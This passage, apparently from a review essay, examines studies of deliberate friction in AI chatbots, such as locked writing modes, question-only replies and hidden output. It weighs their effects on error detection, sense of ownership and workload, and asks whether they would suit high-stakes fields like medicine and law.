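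The system did not clearly make people better at finding errors. The difference between 44% and 38% was too small to be reliable, and the two groups with delayed access did almost equally well. The published figures imply that the standard chatbot and Engage-to-Unlock groups each noticed about 49% of the flaws, compared with 53% for the time-matched group. The Engage-to-Unlock group correctly classified 90% of the flaws they noticed, compared with 78% for the standard chatbot group.

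Su and colleagues suggest that people checked faster because they had already done much of the thinking while writing. That is plausible, since the passages used the same sources as the essay. But the extra effort they put into the essay might also have tired them, so they hurried through the rest. Either explanation fits the results, since the group took less time and still missed half of the flaws.

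The comparison with the time-matched group is weaker than it looks. The researchers recruited that group after the others, so its members may have differed from the start. Because of a timer fault, 14 of the 94 never got the writing mode when they should have, and another 20 finished without it for other reasons. Among the 60 who did get it, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing. People with Engage-to-Unlock checked almost three minutes faster than this group, but the differences in recruitment make it hard to say why.

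It is also unclear whether the lock produced the other differences, because people in both delayed groups could ask for guidance throughout and the standard chatbot had no guidance mode. Most messages in the delayed groups went to the guidance mode, and fewer than half of the people who unlocked the writing mode with Engage-to-Unlock used it. Offering both modes from the beginning would show whether the lock itself mattered or whether many people just liked having a tutor.

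Another limit of the lock is that it doesn't catch unchecked assumptions, because it tests whether a draft contains an argument, not whether the argument is sound. A user who builds an essay on a false premise can unlock the writing mode as easily as anyone else, and the model may then make that essay more persuasive.

### Six obstacles placed in every exchange

Other designs add a constraint to every message. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six such designs with ordinary ChatGPT and with writing unaided. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words, one under each condition. They then rated how strongly they felt that each text was their own, from 1 to 5. The average rating for texts written with ordinary ChatGPT was 2.0.

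| Design | Constraint | Rise in ownership over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The model replies only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Less is More | The model replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears after 15 seconds and the user must reveal it again | 1.21 |
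| User Echo | The user must draft an answer before the model replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |

Writing without AI raised ownership most, by 2.71 points. Participants also remembered the text best when they had written it alone. When they later tried to reproduce it, they scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for text written with ChatGPT. All the designs except User Echo led to better scores than ChatGPT, and Elenchus had the largest improvement, at 0.40. Only Elenchus and Less is More made people significantly better at picking out their own sentences from similar ones.

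User Echo had a weak result even though it is the closest of the six to cognitive forcing. It led people to offer their own ideas first, but the model then gave them polished text that they could use as it was, and they may not have read it closely. If so, making people think before they see an answer doesn't ensure that they examine it.

All six designs increased workload, frustration and time. Writing a text took 3.15 minutes on average with ChatGPT and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Every design was slower on average than writing without AI, which removes much of the reason for using an assistant on a task like this. For most everyday requests, this burden would far exceed any loss the friction could prevent.

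People also often put their effort into the wrong things. One participant met Think Multiplier's word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. A third complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". With the two designs that hid the reply, people worried about losing the text when they could have been thinking about what it said. The remarks about Elenchus suggest that timing matters too. Its questions helped a participant who was still looking for an argument but annoyed one who had already chosen a side and wanted supporting facts.

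Chen and Gero didn't test whether any of the designs helped people notice mistakes. People who remember a text and feel that it is their own may have paid closer attention to it, but they can also feel strongly attached to a text that contains an error. Someone who has defended a false claim in their own words might even be slower to give it up.

### Users who resist and users who tire

Whether friction works also depends on the user. Kocaballi and colleagues gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas and made its output harder to use in three ways. The tool hid every second word in one version, showed the words slowly, one at a time, in another, and described its idea only through a cryptic metaphor in the third.

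Some of the designers made good use of this. They picked out keywords from the broken text, came up with their own ideas while they waited, and treated the metaphors as puzzles. One called the experience "liberating". Another designer rejected all three versions, saying, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." This designer had copied the AI's ideas word for word when using the ordinary version of the tool.

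Kocaballi and colleagues warn that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it. The evidence that this is generally true is thin, since it comes largely from one designer. The researchers recommend letting users switch friction off, because people abandon tools they can't control. But if the pattern is general, users who copy answers without reading them would probably be the first to switch it off. The researchers also recommend explaining what the friction is for, so that it doesn't look like a fault.

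Another designer gave up when the metaphors appeared, saying, "This is where I would tap out." The researchers call this friction fatigue and suggest that a system should reduce friction as a session goes on. But every participant saw the versions in the same order, with the metaphors last, so the designer may have been tired or may have disliked metaphors.

When a system warns users at every turn, they can learn that most warnings don't matter and may then click past one that does. This is another reason to interrupt them only for doubtful premises and serious errors.

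### From laboratory tasks to medicine, law and analysis

The tests of these designs used laboratory tasks or simulations: card puzzles, coloured blocks, hotel bookings, household chores, short essays and design ideas. None involved patients, legal clients or analysts making real decisions. Kocaballi and colleagues write that most earlier work on friction concerned high-stakes settings such as aviation and medicine, where it was meant to prevent serious errors. Those earlier results may not carry over to chat models, which produce long answers instead of a single recommendation.

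Two practices described earlier come closer to these fields. Systems that ask for missing details before answering a health question add friction, but their tests used exam questions and written patient descriptions. Intelligence analysts use the key assumptions check, but the guide that describes it supports it with cases like the sniper attacks, not a controlled trial.

Some of the laboratory designs would be a poor choice in medicine. Hiding every second word can help a designer find a new idea, but it could remove the "not" from "do not take this with naproxen". A model that replies only with questions, like Elenchus, would leave a patient without advice, which can itself cause serious harm. In an emergency, even a short delay might do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent.

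Friction seems more promising when it concerns one specific fact. A legal assistant could ask someone to confirm who the other party is before telling them how long they have to appeal, because the deadline is different if that party is a federal agency. An assistant for analysts could show the dates and the definition of revenue it used for a figure, and require a click to confirm them before it puts the figure in a public filing. These steps take a few seconds and direct the user's attention to the assumption that could be wrong.

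To test whether this friction works, researchers would have to plant realistic errors in some of the advice and measure how many errors people caught, how much good advice they rejected and how long they took. A comparison group should see the same assumption stated in a sentence, with nothing to click. If that group caught as many errors, the extra friction would inconvenience people without helping them catch more.
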